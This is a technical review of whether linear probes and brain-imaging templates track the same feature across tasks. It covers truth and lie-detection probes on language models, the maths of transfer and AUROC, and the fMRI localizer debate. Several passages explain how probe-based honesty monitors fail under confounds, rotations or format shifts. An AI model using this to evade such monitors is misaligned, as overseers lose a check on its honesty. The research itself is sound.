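# Do probes track the same feature when the task changes? Evidence from language models and brain imaging

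## What probes and templates are, and what it means to track a feature

A probe is a classifier or regression, usually linear, that predicts a label from the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. Researchers often train a probe on one simple kind of text whose correct labels they know, then apply it to text whose labels they don't know. The probe may not track the same property in both kinds of text.

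For example, a researcher studying truth might collect short sentences about cities, some true ("The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine") and some false ("The city of Baghdad is in China"), and find a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates the two. The researcher might then use that direction to judge whether the model believes what it tells a user in a long conversation. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tried something similar on two open models with eight billion parameters each. They trained linear probes on true and false statements about six topics, including cities, and tested the probes on chats in which an assistant says something true or false. The probes worked well on short chats that ended with the falsehood, but very poorly on longer chats in which the falsehood came earlier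 and other talk followed. The researchers scripted the chats in advance and counted any falsehood as a lie, so even the successful results are about detecting false content and don't show what the model believes.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and gives each token a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two operations in every layer. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses only the final token's vector to compute the probabilities of the next token. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives rather than replacing it, and the running sum is called the residual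 stream. In symbols, r′ = r + Δ, where r is the vector entering the layer, Δ is the layer's output and r′ is the vector passed to the next layer. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) lists this additive rule among the standard properties of models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA.

An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. In most of these studies, that vector is the state of the residual stream. It has 4,096 numbers in the models that Ichmoukhamedov and Martens used. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's processing, that the activations encode.

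Ichmoukhamedov and Martens read one activation per chat, at the last token. When small talk follows a falsehood, attention may have carried little information about the falsehood to that token. To test this, they ended every chat with a fixed phrase asking the model to consider whether the conversation contained lies, and transfer from short to long chats improved greatly. A control phrase asking the model to count letters also helped, but less. So at least part of the original failure to transfer probably came from where they took the reading and the wording before it, and the model may have encoded falsehood the same way throughout.

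### How to build a probe

Building a probe starts with contrasting examples. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built their city sentences from a single pattern, "The city of [city] is in [country]", and chose the wrong countries so that each country appeared about as often in the false sentences as in the true ones. Otherwise, sentences ending in "China" might have been mostly true, and a probe could have scored well by detecting that word. The word would then have been a confound, a property that varies with the concept in the training examples and can determine the probe's output in its place.

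The next step is to choose a layer and a token. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a true sentence (Toronto is in Canada) and a false one (Chicago is in Canada), copied single activations from the true run into the false run, and measured how far each copy pushed the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One group of influential activations was at the last word of the sentence and its closing full stop. For the LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion parameters, they chose the full stop at layer 15. The choice of token matters because, when they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes clustered by that word regardless of whether the sentence was true.

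Then the researcher fits a direction. The simplest method subtracts the average activation of the false examples from the average activation of the true ones: θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Logistic regression instead finds the weights that best predict the labels. The two methods can give different directions when the sentences also vary in a second feature whose direction is not at right angles to the direction for truth. Logistic regression will then tilt its direction to cancel the interference from the second feature. The tilted direction sorts the training sentences well, but it is no longer the best guess at how the model encodes truth. For a graded property, researchers use a regression instead of a classifier. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, had a language model grade texts for complexity from 0 to 10 and fitted a linear regression that predicts the grade from the activation at the last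 token.

To apply the probe to a new text, the researcher records the text's activation x at the same layer and corresponding token, computes the score θ·x, and compares it with a threshold. A change of format can shift all activations together, putting true and false statements on the same side of the threshold. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens removed such shifts by subtracting the average activation of each format and topic before training and testing. Their accuracies therefore reflect only the direction θ, and they point out that applying the probe to a single new conversation would require first finding the right average for it. Many studies avoid the threshold by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. A monitor would still need a threshold to classify texts in a new setting, even if the AUROC there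 were high.

Brain imaging researchers use a similar method, and some of the terms here come from their field. They use a localizer task to estimate a pattern or identify a brain region, or, in a model, a set of units. They then use the result in a separate target task. In this example, the labelled city sentences are the localizer task and the conversation is the target task. A template is an activation pattern or direction that researchers estimate in one task and compare with activations in another. The direction of a linear probe can serve as a template.

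### Four claims about one reading

Researchers can draw four different conclusions from a good score, and they often conflate them. The weakest, called decoding, is that the activations in this task contain information about the concept. A probe that correctly labels unseen city sentences is enough to establish this.

A direction transfers if it decodes a concept in the target task as well as in the localizer task. To test this, researchers train a probe on one dataset or task and score it on another, which brain-imaging researchers call cross-decoding. Training a new probe on the target task can't replace this test, because the new probe would find the information even if the model encoded it along an entirely different direction. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y"). In their two larger models, these probes reached more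 than 95% accuracy on a very different subject, the meaning of Spanish words.

Specificity is the claim that the direction responds to this concept and not to others that correlate with it. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of a city sentence and the log probability that their largest model assigned to it. For negated city sentences, the correlation was −0.63. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. A probe for truth should stay accurate when the correlation reverses, unlike a probe for probable text. The probes they trained on probable and improbable text did fall below chance on datasets where probability and truth were negatively correlated.

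Other correlated features are harder to remove. Researchers need sentences whose truth is settled, and the true ones are usually also widely believed and easy to verify. Marks and Tegmark concede that their data cannot separate truth from "commonly believed". Transfer between topics therefore doesn't show that a probe tracks truth specifically, because a direction for what most people believe would carry over from cities to Spanish words just as well as a direction for truth.

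The last claim is that the model uses the feature, meaning that its later computation relies on what the probe reads. A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to use. Marks and Tegmark tested use by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations during a run to see how the output changes. On false sentences about Spanish words, the direction that logistic regression had found in the city sentences moved the 13-billion-parameter model only 13% of the way towards the answer it gives for true sentences. The difference of means from the same city sentences moved it 77% of the way, although the two probes classified the Spanish sentences about equally well. A causal effect also doesn't show that the direction is specific to truth. In the same experiment, a difference of means between probable and improbable text reached 70%, perhaps because truth and probability are so highly correlated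 in that dataset (0.95).

A probe tracks the same feature in a new task if it transfers to that task and is specific to the feature in both the localizer and target tasks. Transfer implies decoding, but it does not imply use, since an activation can encode whether a sentence is true without affecting the model's output. Claims about what a model believes require use as well. A failed transfer test does not prove that the model has switched to another feature. The threshold may have moved, or the information may sit at another token, as the closing phrase in the chat experiment suggests.

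### Two standards for a representation

Philosophers have tried to define when an internal state represents a property rather than just correlating with it. *Use and usability* (2026) illustrates the difference with a person who puts on prism glasses and reaches to the left for an object on the right. It argues that the person's internal states carry as much information about the scene as before, so information alone gives no reason to call anything in them a mistake.

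Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests that experimenters can run with probes. Harding considers a system that performs a task D, defined by a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. A pattern of activations over those inputs represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform D, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property.

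A probe that succeeds on unseen inputs shows that the activations carry information about a property. To test whether the model uses that information, the experimenter alters an activation so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain while probes for other properties keep nearly the same predictions. The output should then get worse in the way one would expect. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" with a verb. If the experimenter removes the information about whether the subject is singular, the model should give "is" and "are" similar probabilities. A confident switch to "was" would not be evidence of use, even if it made the output worse. To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter instead corrects an activation and checks whether the output improves. If the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical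 because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, changing the activation to represent the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

Specificity requires holding other properties fixed. Harding admits that no experiment can do this fully, because nobody can train a probe for every other property. She suggests controlling for the properties that could plausibly help explain the behaviour, or testing on inputs where the usual correlations between properties don't hold.

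All three of Harding's criteria refer to a single task, D. A model could encode grammatical number along one direction in one task and along another direction in a second task, and meet the criteria in both. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts this task-relativity for Harding's practical purposes but holds that a general account should avoid it. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion because, it argues, representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success or failure. Task-relativity matters more than the misrepresentation criterion for a probe that moves between tasks, because meeting the criteria in the localizer task implies nothing about the target task.

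Herrmann and Levinstein set a standard for belief in particular. They propose four criteria, each of which a representation can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: they respect logic and survive rephrasing, so that a strong belief that Paris is in France goes with a strong disbelief that Paris is not in France.
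- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subject domains.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

Accuracy or coherence alone is weak evidence that a probe tracks truth. In earlier work, the same two philosophers re-examined probes that scored above 80% on common facts and found that accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences. Coherence alone can't distinguish truth from "believed by most Westerners", which also obeys the rules of logic well enough to pass a coherence test.

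Uniformity is the criterion that justifies using a direction found with city sentences on other subjects. A researcher can check the other three criteria within the localizer task, where the labels are known, and still have no reason to trust the direction elsewhere. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's strict definition, a model that stores truth along the same line for two subjects but with the sign reversed uses two decoding schemes. Marks and Tegmark found such a reversal in the 13-billion-parameter model, where true and false sentences separate in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of comparison share one direction. When the signs are reversed, the information is fully present, but a probe trained on one set gets the answers systematically wrong on the other.

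Saurez and colleagues argue that the architecture forces any feature a linear map can decode to lie in a subspace that stays the same in every context, and they offer a proof. However, their definition of such a feature already requires that one linear readout recover it in all contexts. A transfer test is needed to determine whether truth meets that definition.

Herrmann and Levinstein's subject domains include the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Moving from labelled sentences to a conversation is a larger change, because the instructions and the model's task change along with the subject. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, report that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks, and that a simple instruction to judge correctness alters both their geometry and how well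 probes generalise. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that directions for factuality can change even within one conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein would still count a decoding method as uniform if it specified in advance which layer to read for each kind of sentence, but a researcher who applies one fixed direction from city sentences to a conversation has no such rule.

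## What the mathematics says about transfer

A probe with a fixed direction can fail in a new task for several unrelated reasons, and a two-dimensional example can show most of them. Let z be the concept, such as whether a sentence is true (+1) or false (−1), and let c be a confound, such as whether the sentence is about a famous place (+1) or an obscure one (−1). Suppose the model's activation is x = (z, 2c), with no noise, so that it encodes c twice as strongly as z. Half the sentences are true, and in the localizer task c matches z in 95% of all sentences.

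Among the true sentences, c averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so their mean activation is (1, 1.8). The mean for the false sentences is (−1, −1.8), and the difference of means is θ = (2, 3.6). The probe therefore gives each sentence the score θ·x = 2z + 7.2c. A true sentence scores 9.2 if its place is famous and −5.2 if it is obscure. A false sentence scores 5.2 if its place is famous and −9.2 if it is obscure. With a threshold at zero, the probe classifies every sentence by whether its place is famous, and it gets 95% of them right.

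| Task | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Localizer task: c matches z in 95% of sentences | 95% | 0.998 |
| Target task: c is independent of z | 50% | 0.75 |
| Target task: c is always the opposite of z | 0% | 0 |
| Target task: c as in the localizer task, second axis shifted by 3 | 50% | 0.998 |

When fame and truth are unrelated, accuracy falls to chance but the AUROC falls only to 0.75. A random pair of one true and one false sentence has four equally likely combinations of famous and obscure places. The probe ranks the false sentence higher in only one of these, when the true sentence is about an obscure place and the false one is about a famous place. A researcher who reported only the AUROC might conclude that the probe transfers moderately well, even though the same scores separate famous places from obscure ones with an AUROC of 1.

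In the last row, the target task adds 3 to the second axis of every activation, as a new prompt format might. Every score rises by 3 × 3.6 = 10.8, so even the lowest becomes positive and the probe classifies every sentence as true. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same.

Logistic regression would have done better here if run long enough. It would find the direction (1, 0), which classifies all the localizer sentences correctly, including the 5% where fame and truth disagree. Without those exceptions, the data would contain only the activations (1, 2) and (−1, −2), which are not enough to distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for fame.

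### The AUROC of a transferred probe

Real activations are noisy. Suppose that in the target task the activations of each class, true and false, follow a Gaussian distribution. Call the difference between the two class means d. Call the covariance matrix within each class S; it records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. A probe with weights w gives true sentences an average score that is w·d higher than the average for false ones, and within each class the scores have variance wᵀSw. Now draw one true and one false sentence at random. The difference between their scores has mean w·d and variance 2wᵀSw. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

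AUROC = Φ( w·d / √(2wᵀSw) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use this textbook formula as a step in a longer proof. They point out that only the scores have to be Gaussian, which is a much weaker assumption than Gaussian activations. If the two classes have different covariances, S is their average. The formula contains no threshold and no overall mean, which is why a shift common to all activations leaves the AUROC alone. The sign of w·d decides whether the AUROC lies above or below 0.5.

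The probe with the highest possible AUROC in the target task is v = S⁻¹d. Since d = Sv, the numerator w·d equals wᵀSv, and the formula becomes

AUROC = Φ( m · cosₛ(w, v) / √2 ), with cosₛ(w, v) = wᵀSv / √(wᵀSw · vᵀSv).

The number m = √(dᵀS⁻¹d) measures how well the best linear probe could separate the classes in the target task, and it doesn't depend on w. The localizer task affects transfer only through cosₛ(w, v), a cosine that weights each dimension by how much the target activations vary along it.

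The plain cosine between w and v can be very different from the weighted cosine. Suppose that in the target task the class means differ by 2 on the first axis, where the standard deviation is 1. The second axis contains no information about the concept and has a standard deviation of 0.01. The best probe is then (1, 0). A probe with weights (1, 10) has a plain cosine of 0.10 with the best probe (an angle of 84 degrees), so it looks like a probe for something else. But its large second weight multiplies values that hardly vary, so the weighted cosine is 0.995 and the AUROC is 0.920, against a best possible 0.921.

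This effect can be large in language models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) estimate that the models' activations vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. They found that a weighted cosine predicted almost perfectly how well truth probes transferred. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte then tested the relationship on 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and ordinary text classification, using logistic-regression probes from three models. A linear fit on the weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variance in transfer AUROC in each of eight combinations of model, layer and subject, compared with 6% to 72% for the plain cosine.

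These fits are straight because the two papers weight by the covariance of all target activations together, which for balanced classes is S + ¼ddᵀ. If s is the probe's signal-to-noise ratio, w·d / √(wᵀSw), the cosine computed this way is close to s / √(4 + s²) when the classes are far apart. This cosine and the AUROC both level off in much the same way as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. At s = 1, for example, the cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76. Weighting by the within-class covariance S instead gives the curved relation derived above, which a straight line fits less well (R² of 0.83). The fit also weakens, to an R² of 0.79, when the reference probe in the target task is a difference of means instead of a near-optimal probe.

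The weighted cosine is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it, because computing v takes labelled examples from the target task, and anyone who has those can measure the AUROC directly. The formula also shows that a probe can reach a high AUROC without being closely aligned with the best probe. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte report values of m above 20 for every dataset, though some of the datasets have far fewer examples than the activations have dimensions, which probably inflates the estimates. If m were 20, a probe whose within-class cosine with the best one was only 0.1 would still reach an AUROC of 0.92.

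### Weights and activation patterns

Brain-imaging researchers were the first to work out another reason why two probes can read the same feature with nearly perpendicular weights. Many of them trained classifiers on brain recordings and then treated the largest weights as a map of where the brain encodes something. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed with small examples why this goes wrong. In one example, the first recording channel picks up the signal of interest plus a strong heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first to remove the heartbeat, so its weights are (1, −1). The second channel gets as much weight as the first, although it contains no information about the signal.

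In their second example, a channel with no class information gets twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel alone correlates with the class at 0.83. With weights (1, 2), the correlation rises to 0.92, because the noise in the two channels is correlated and the second channel helps cancel the noise in the first.

The weights describe how to extract a signal. How strongly the signal shows up in each channel is a separate question, and the answer is what Haufe and colleagues call the activation pattern. In both examples the pattern is (1, 0) up to scale. They prove that each set of weights has exactly one corresponding pattern, which for a single probe is

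a = Σw / var(w·x)

where Σ is the covariance of all the activations. For the optimal probe v this gives a multiple of d, so the pattern of an optimal classifier is the difference of means.

Adding a second task to the heartbeat example shows the consequence for transfer. The signal is z = ±1, and the heartbeat n has a standard deviation of 3. In the localizer task, the activation is (z + n, n). In the target task, the heartbeat enters the first channel with the opposite sign, so the activation is (z − n, n). The best weights are (1, −1) in the localizer task and (1, 1) in the target task, which are at right angles, but the pattern is (1, 0) in both. A researcher who compared only the weights would wrongly conclude that the signal had moved.

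The right angle does affect decoding, however. In the target task, the localizer weights compute z − 2n, which doubles the heartbeat instead of removing it, and the AUROC drops from 1 to 0.59. Using the pattern as a template means reading only the first channel, which gives an AUROC of 0.68 in both tasks. Haufe and colleagues suggest a better option: keep the pattern and recompute the weights from the covariance of the new data, w = Σ⁻¹a. In this example, the recomputed weights are (1, 1), which are the best weights for the target task, and recomputing them requires no labels.

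That repair assumes that the localizer task produced the right pattern, but a confound makes the pattern wrong. In the famous-places example, the pattern is (2, 3.6). If fame and truth are unrelated in the target task, recomputing the weights changes the score from 2z + 7.2c to 2z + 1.8c. This is a large improvement, and without noise it puts every sentence on the correct side of zero. But the score still responds to fame almost as strongly as to truth, so a little noise would bring back errors on sentences where z and c have opposite signs. Haufe and colleagues concede that when two brain processes rise and fall together, no analysis of the recordings can establish whether the brain links them or the experimenter's choice of stimuli made them correlate.

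Weights and patterns differ just as much in language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two models solve questions from 25 tasks step by step. They copied the activation at each token of the reasoning into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the copy made that answer correct. They trained linear probes to predict this outcome from the activation. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern pointed in almost the same direction as the difference of means, with a median cosine of 0.99.

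They also trained each probe five times on overlapping subsets of the questions. For the weights, the median cosine between the two least similar versions of a probe was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, compared with 0.99 for the patterns. Because the weights differ even between probes trained for the same task on largely the same questions, a cosine between the weights of probes for two tasks has to be compared with a baseline below 1.

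The difference of means is not always a safer choice than logistic regression, because it picks up whatever correlates with the label in the localizer task, as in the famous places example. Logistic regression can remove such a confound if the localizer data contain enough exceptions, but it relies on correlations in the noise that may not hold in the target task. Which risk is greater depends on how the two tasks differ. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) recommends interpreting only a decoder's accuracy, not its weights. For transfer, this means that a probe's score in the target task is better evidence than the angle between two probes.

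### How transfer fails

A shifted threshold is the mildest failure, because the probe's ranking of examples still holds and a few labelled examples from the target task are enough to set a new cut-off. A confound is harder to notice, because the transfer score stays high as long as the confound is still correlated with the concept in the same way.

In a rotation, the model encodes the same concept along a different direction in the target task. This can happen when the instructions change, or when developers retrain a model and keep the old probe. If the noise is equal in all directions, a rotation by an angle φ multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by cos φ. AUROC falls slowly at first. With m = 3, a rotation of 60 degrees halves the ratio but lowers the AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.86. At 90 degrees the AUROC is 0.5. A confound that has lost its relation to the concept can produce the same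 intermediate scores. To distinguish the two failures, a researcher needs target examples in which the suspected confound varies separately from the concept.

A probe can also transfer with its sign reversed, as in Marks and Tegmark's comparisons of numbers, and its AUROC then falls well below 0.5. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues built a dataset in which the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. They labelled true statements as lies because they break that instruction. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Given these labels, the probe had probably learned, in part, to treat falsehood as a sign of an honest answer.

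In the best-known reversal, a change of labels made linear probes succeed on a model trained on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model only on sequences of Othello moves, then probed its activations for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, while nonlinear probes got fewer than 2% wrong, which suggested that the model encoded the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes worked very well when the labels "black" and "white" were replaced with "mine" and "yours", as seen by the player whose turn it is.

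Let o be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when o·t = +1. Suppose the model encodes o along one direction. On Black's turns, which make up half of the positions, the researchers' concept of colour matches the model's concept of ownership, so a probe for "black" trained only on those turns will find that direction and classify every disc on them correctly. On White's turns, the same probe will get every disc wrong. Over all turns together, black and white discs have the same average activation along that direction, so a linear probe for colour finds nothing there.

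Othello is an extreme case of mixing, in which the way a model encodes a concept depends on the context. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) proposes a formal model of this. It builds an activation from pairs, each consisting of a content vector f and a role vector r. In "The actor will see the chef", "actor" is paired with the role of subject, "see" with verb and "chef" with object. Multiplying every number in f by every number in r gives the product f⊗r, and a fixed linear map turns the sum of these products into the activation. Fitted to sentences of this one form, the formal model accounted for over 90% of the variance in the activations of three models built to represent whole sentences and over 60% in three ordinary language models.

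In this scheme, a linear probe extracts the content of one role. A probe for the subject is unaffected by the object, even though the vector for "chef" is the same in both roles. Zhang and McCoy used grammatical positions and places in a digit sequence as roles. It is speculation that a whole task can act as a role, but the algebra shows what would follow. Let g be the difference between the contents "true" and "false", and let r₁ and r₂ be the roles for the localizer and target tasks. Leaving out the linear map, the difference of means in the localizer task is g⊗r₁. Used as a probe in the target task, it scores true sentences higher than false ones by |g|²(r₁·r₂) on average. If the roles coincide, transfer is complete. If they are at right angles, the average scores are equal, although the model uses the same vector g for truth in both tasks. If they are opposite, the sign flips, as it does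 between Black's turns and White's.

The same algebra limits what we can conclude from a probe trained on several tasks at once. When r₁ and r₂ are at right angles, the direction g⊗(r₁ + r₂) separates true from false in both tasks. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe jointly on all their datasets, found that it worked on each of them, and concluded that this confirmed the model contains general directions for truth. They are right if "general" means that one direction decodes every dataset, but such a direction can also exist when the model encodes truth separately in each task, because the joint probe can add the encodings together.

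A localizer task may also be too narrow to reveal what a direction responds to. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons, and linear combinations of neurons, in the language model BERT. People often saw a clear theme in the top sentences from any one dataset, but the same neuron or direction often appeared to stand for a different theme in the top sentences from another. The researchers traced this partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a small part of all possible English sentences.

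The probe with weights (1, 10) shows how narrow sampling can also make a reading less accurate. Its second weight was harmless because the second axis had a standard deviation of 0.01. If a researcher trained the probe on such data and then used it on a task where the second axis has a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC would fall from 0.92 to 0.56, even though the concept is still on the first axis and equally strong. The localizer data could not have revealed the problem, because an axis that hardly varies there has almost no effect on the scores.

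### Control tasks and their limits

A sufficiently flexible probe can learn a labelling that the model does not encode. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to detect this. For a part-of-speech probe, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The language model could not have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word goes with which tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. High accuracy with low selectivity suggests that the probe learned much of the labelling itself.

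Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted the idea to their reasoning chains. Activations from early tokens produced the correct answer more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored well just by estimating how far along the chain a token was. In one control, they gave all activations at the same position a single random label. In another, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any other link between activations and labels. The real probes beat the shuffled-label control by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

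The first control doesn't work when the probes are tested on other tasks, because random labels for the positions in one task have no relation to random labels in another. In the second control, which still works, probes that had learned only the success rate of each position reached an average AUROC of 0.52 and 0.51 on new tasks, compared with 0.66 and 0.63 for the real probes. This is good evidence that position doesn't explain the transfer, but any other property that the tasks share still might. The famous places example shows that a probe that mostly tracks a confound can reach an AUROC of this size.

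Selectivity would not have revealed that confound even in the localizer task. The sentences there have only four distinct activations among them, so a linear probe could hardly do better than 50% on random labels for individual sentences. Its selectivity would therefore be high, at about 45 percentage points, even though the probe sorts sentences by fame. Control tasks detect memorisation by the probe, but this probe would be using the fame of a place, which the model does encode.

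In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected to the reasoning behind selectivity. A language model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, they contain exactly as much. On this view, a researcher who wants to know how much information is present should use the most accurate probe available, because a less accurate one gives a worse estimate. That leaves the question of how easily a probe can extract the information.

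Ease of extraction can vary a great deal. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, with a nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output layer. In runs where the model reached about 95% accuracy without arranging the numbers in a circle, a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. By the standard of Pimentel and colleagues, the activations contained the answer, but a linear probe was unsuited to extracting it.

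The amount of information in the activations does not determine whether a probe trained on one task will work on another. In all four versions of the task in the famous-places example, the first axis reveals exactly whether a sentence is true, so the activations always contain the full one bit of information about truth. Yet the fixed probe's accuracy ranges from 95% down to 0% across those versions.

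## Localizer tasks in brain imaging and their confounds

Brain-imaging researchers were using one task to decide where to measure during another long before anyone probed a language model. They mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and the signal in each voxel averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Nearly everyone has areas that respond mainly to faces, to places or to language, but their exact positions differ from person to person. A functional localizer is a short scan that finds one of these areas in each person, so that researchers can measure its response in the main experiment.

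*A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* (Tuckute, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used localizer for language. People in the scanner silently read 12-word sentences and lists of 12 pronounceable nonwords such as "tuping" and "prell". Each word or nonword appears alone for 450 milliseconds, and a picture of a finger at the end of each sentence or list prompts the reader to press a button. Both conditions involve looking at letters and pressing a button, so subtracting the response to nonwords from the response to sentences should remove the response to those activities and leave the response to meaning and grammar.

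The researcher then takes five large outlines of where the language areas usually lie, drawn from scans of 220 other people, and keeps the 10% of voxels in each outline with the strongest statistical preference for sentences. These voxels are the region of interest, and the researcher averages their signal in the target task. This average is a very simple template, with equal weights on the selected voxels and zero on the rest, so it can fail in a new task for the same reasons as a probe. According to Tuckute and colleagues, a contrast can serve as a localizer if it isolates some mental process, produces a robust response in individuals and picks out similar places across people. A contrast can meet all three conditions in the localizer task and still select voxels whose average signal is misleading in the target task.

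### The dispute over separate localizers

In 2006, two groups argued in the journal *NeuroImage* over whether researchers should run localizers as separate scans. In *A critique of functional localisers*, Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006) described a localizer as a part that experimenters have removed from a factorial design. A factorial design tests every combination of its factors' levels, so one with two stimulus types (faces and objects) and two tasks has four conditions.

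Let D₁ be the region's response to faces minus its response to objects during the localizer task, and D₂ the same difference during the target task. The region's general preference for faces is the average, (D₁ + D₂)/2. The task's effect on that preference, called the interaction, is (D₁ − D₂)/2. A separate localizer measures only D₁, which is the sum of these two quantities. If D₁ is 2, the region may prefer faces by 2 in both tasks, or it may have a general preference of 1 and an interaction of 1, in which case D₂ is zero and the region doesn't distinguish faces from objects in the target task. This was the central objection of Friston and Henson (2006) in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*. They pointed out that a standard face localizer often uses an n-back task, in which people watch for pictures that match the one shown a fixed number of steps earlier, and that this task may engage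 different functions and regions from the main experiment.

Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, defended separate localizers largely on statistical grounds. A whole-brain analysis tests tens of thousands of voxels and has to correct for that many chances of a false positive, so it can miss small effects. Testing a handful of regions chosen in advance requires much less correction. As an example of a localizer that led to a clear answer, they cited Epstein and Kanwisher, who had found a region that responds more to scenes than to faces or single objects. In a second experiment, they showed people furnished rooms, the same rooms empty, and the furniture alone in random arrangements. The region responded as strongly to the empty rooms as to the furnished ones, so the layout of the space, not the number of objects, explained its response.

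Friston and Henson replied that statistical power depends on how many voxels a researcher searches, and that a factorial experiment can restrict its search to the same few voxels. It also doesn't need a second scan to keep selection independent of testing. If a and b are two measurements whose noise has equal variance, the covariance of a + b and a − b is var(a) − var(b) = 0. A researcher can therefore select voxels by the sum and test the difference without biasing the test. Saxe and colleagues accepted this but pointed out that the effect used for selection will look too large in the same data. Friston and Henson saw no reason to measure that effect again.

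A question about transfer gives a reason to measure the selecting effect again during the target task, because that measurement is D₂. It requires including faces and objects in the target task, as Friston and Henson wanted, and using data that played no part in choosing the voxels, as Saxe and colleagues wanted. Saxe and colleagues also recommended combining a factorial design with an independent localizer. Their remaining objection was that every added condition leaves less scanning time for the conditions that matter.

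The two sides also disagreed about what a single region can show. Friston and Henson objected that a response found in one region may occur in many others that nobody examined. They thought this had happened with the "fusiform face area". Non-experts often take it to be the place where the brain processes faces, although faces also activate occipital and superior temporal areas. Saxe and colleagues answered that researchers can compare several regions or add a whole-brain analysis, and that many already did.

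### Later tests of consistency

Researchers still use functionally defined regions, although Friston and Henson expected them to disappear from the field. Three later studies measured how stable these regions are.

Duncan, Pattamadilok and colleagues (2009), in *Consistency and variability in functional localisers*, ran the same localizer twice in one session with 45 people. Participants watched words, pictures of objects, scrambled pictures and strings of consonants, and pressed a button when an item repeated. The researchers measured the overlap between the two runs with the Dice coefficient, 2V₁₂/(V₁ + V₂), where V₁ and V₂ are the numbers of active voxels in each run and V₁₂ is the number active in both. It is 1 if the same voxels are active in both runs and 0 if none are. With a lenient threshold for counting a voxel as active, the overlap was 0.64 for the region that responded to words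 and 0.60 for the one that responded to objects. With the strictest threshold, the overlap fell to 0.21, and they found no word region in 8 people and no object region in 18.

The task was the same both times, so these figures show how much measurement noise and the choice of threshold can change a region, and are not evidence that responses depend on context. Any comparison between tasks therefore needs a comparison within one task as its baseline.

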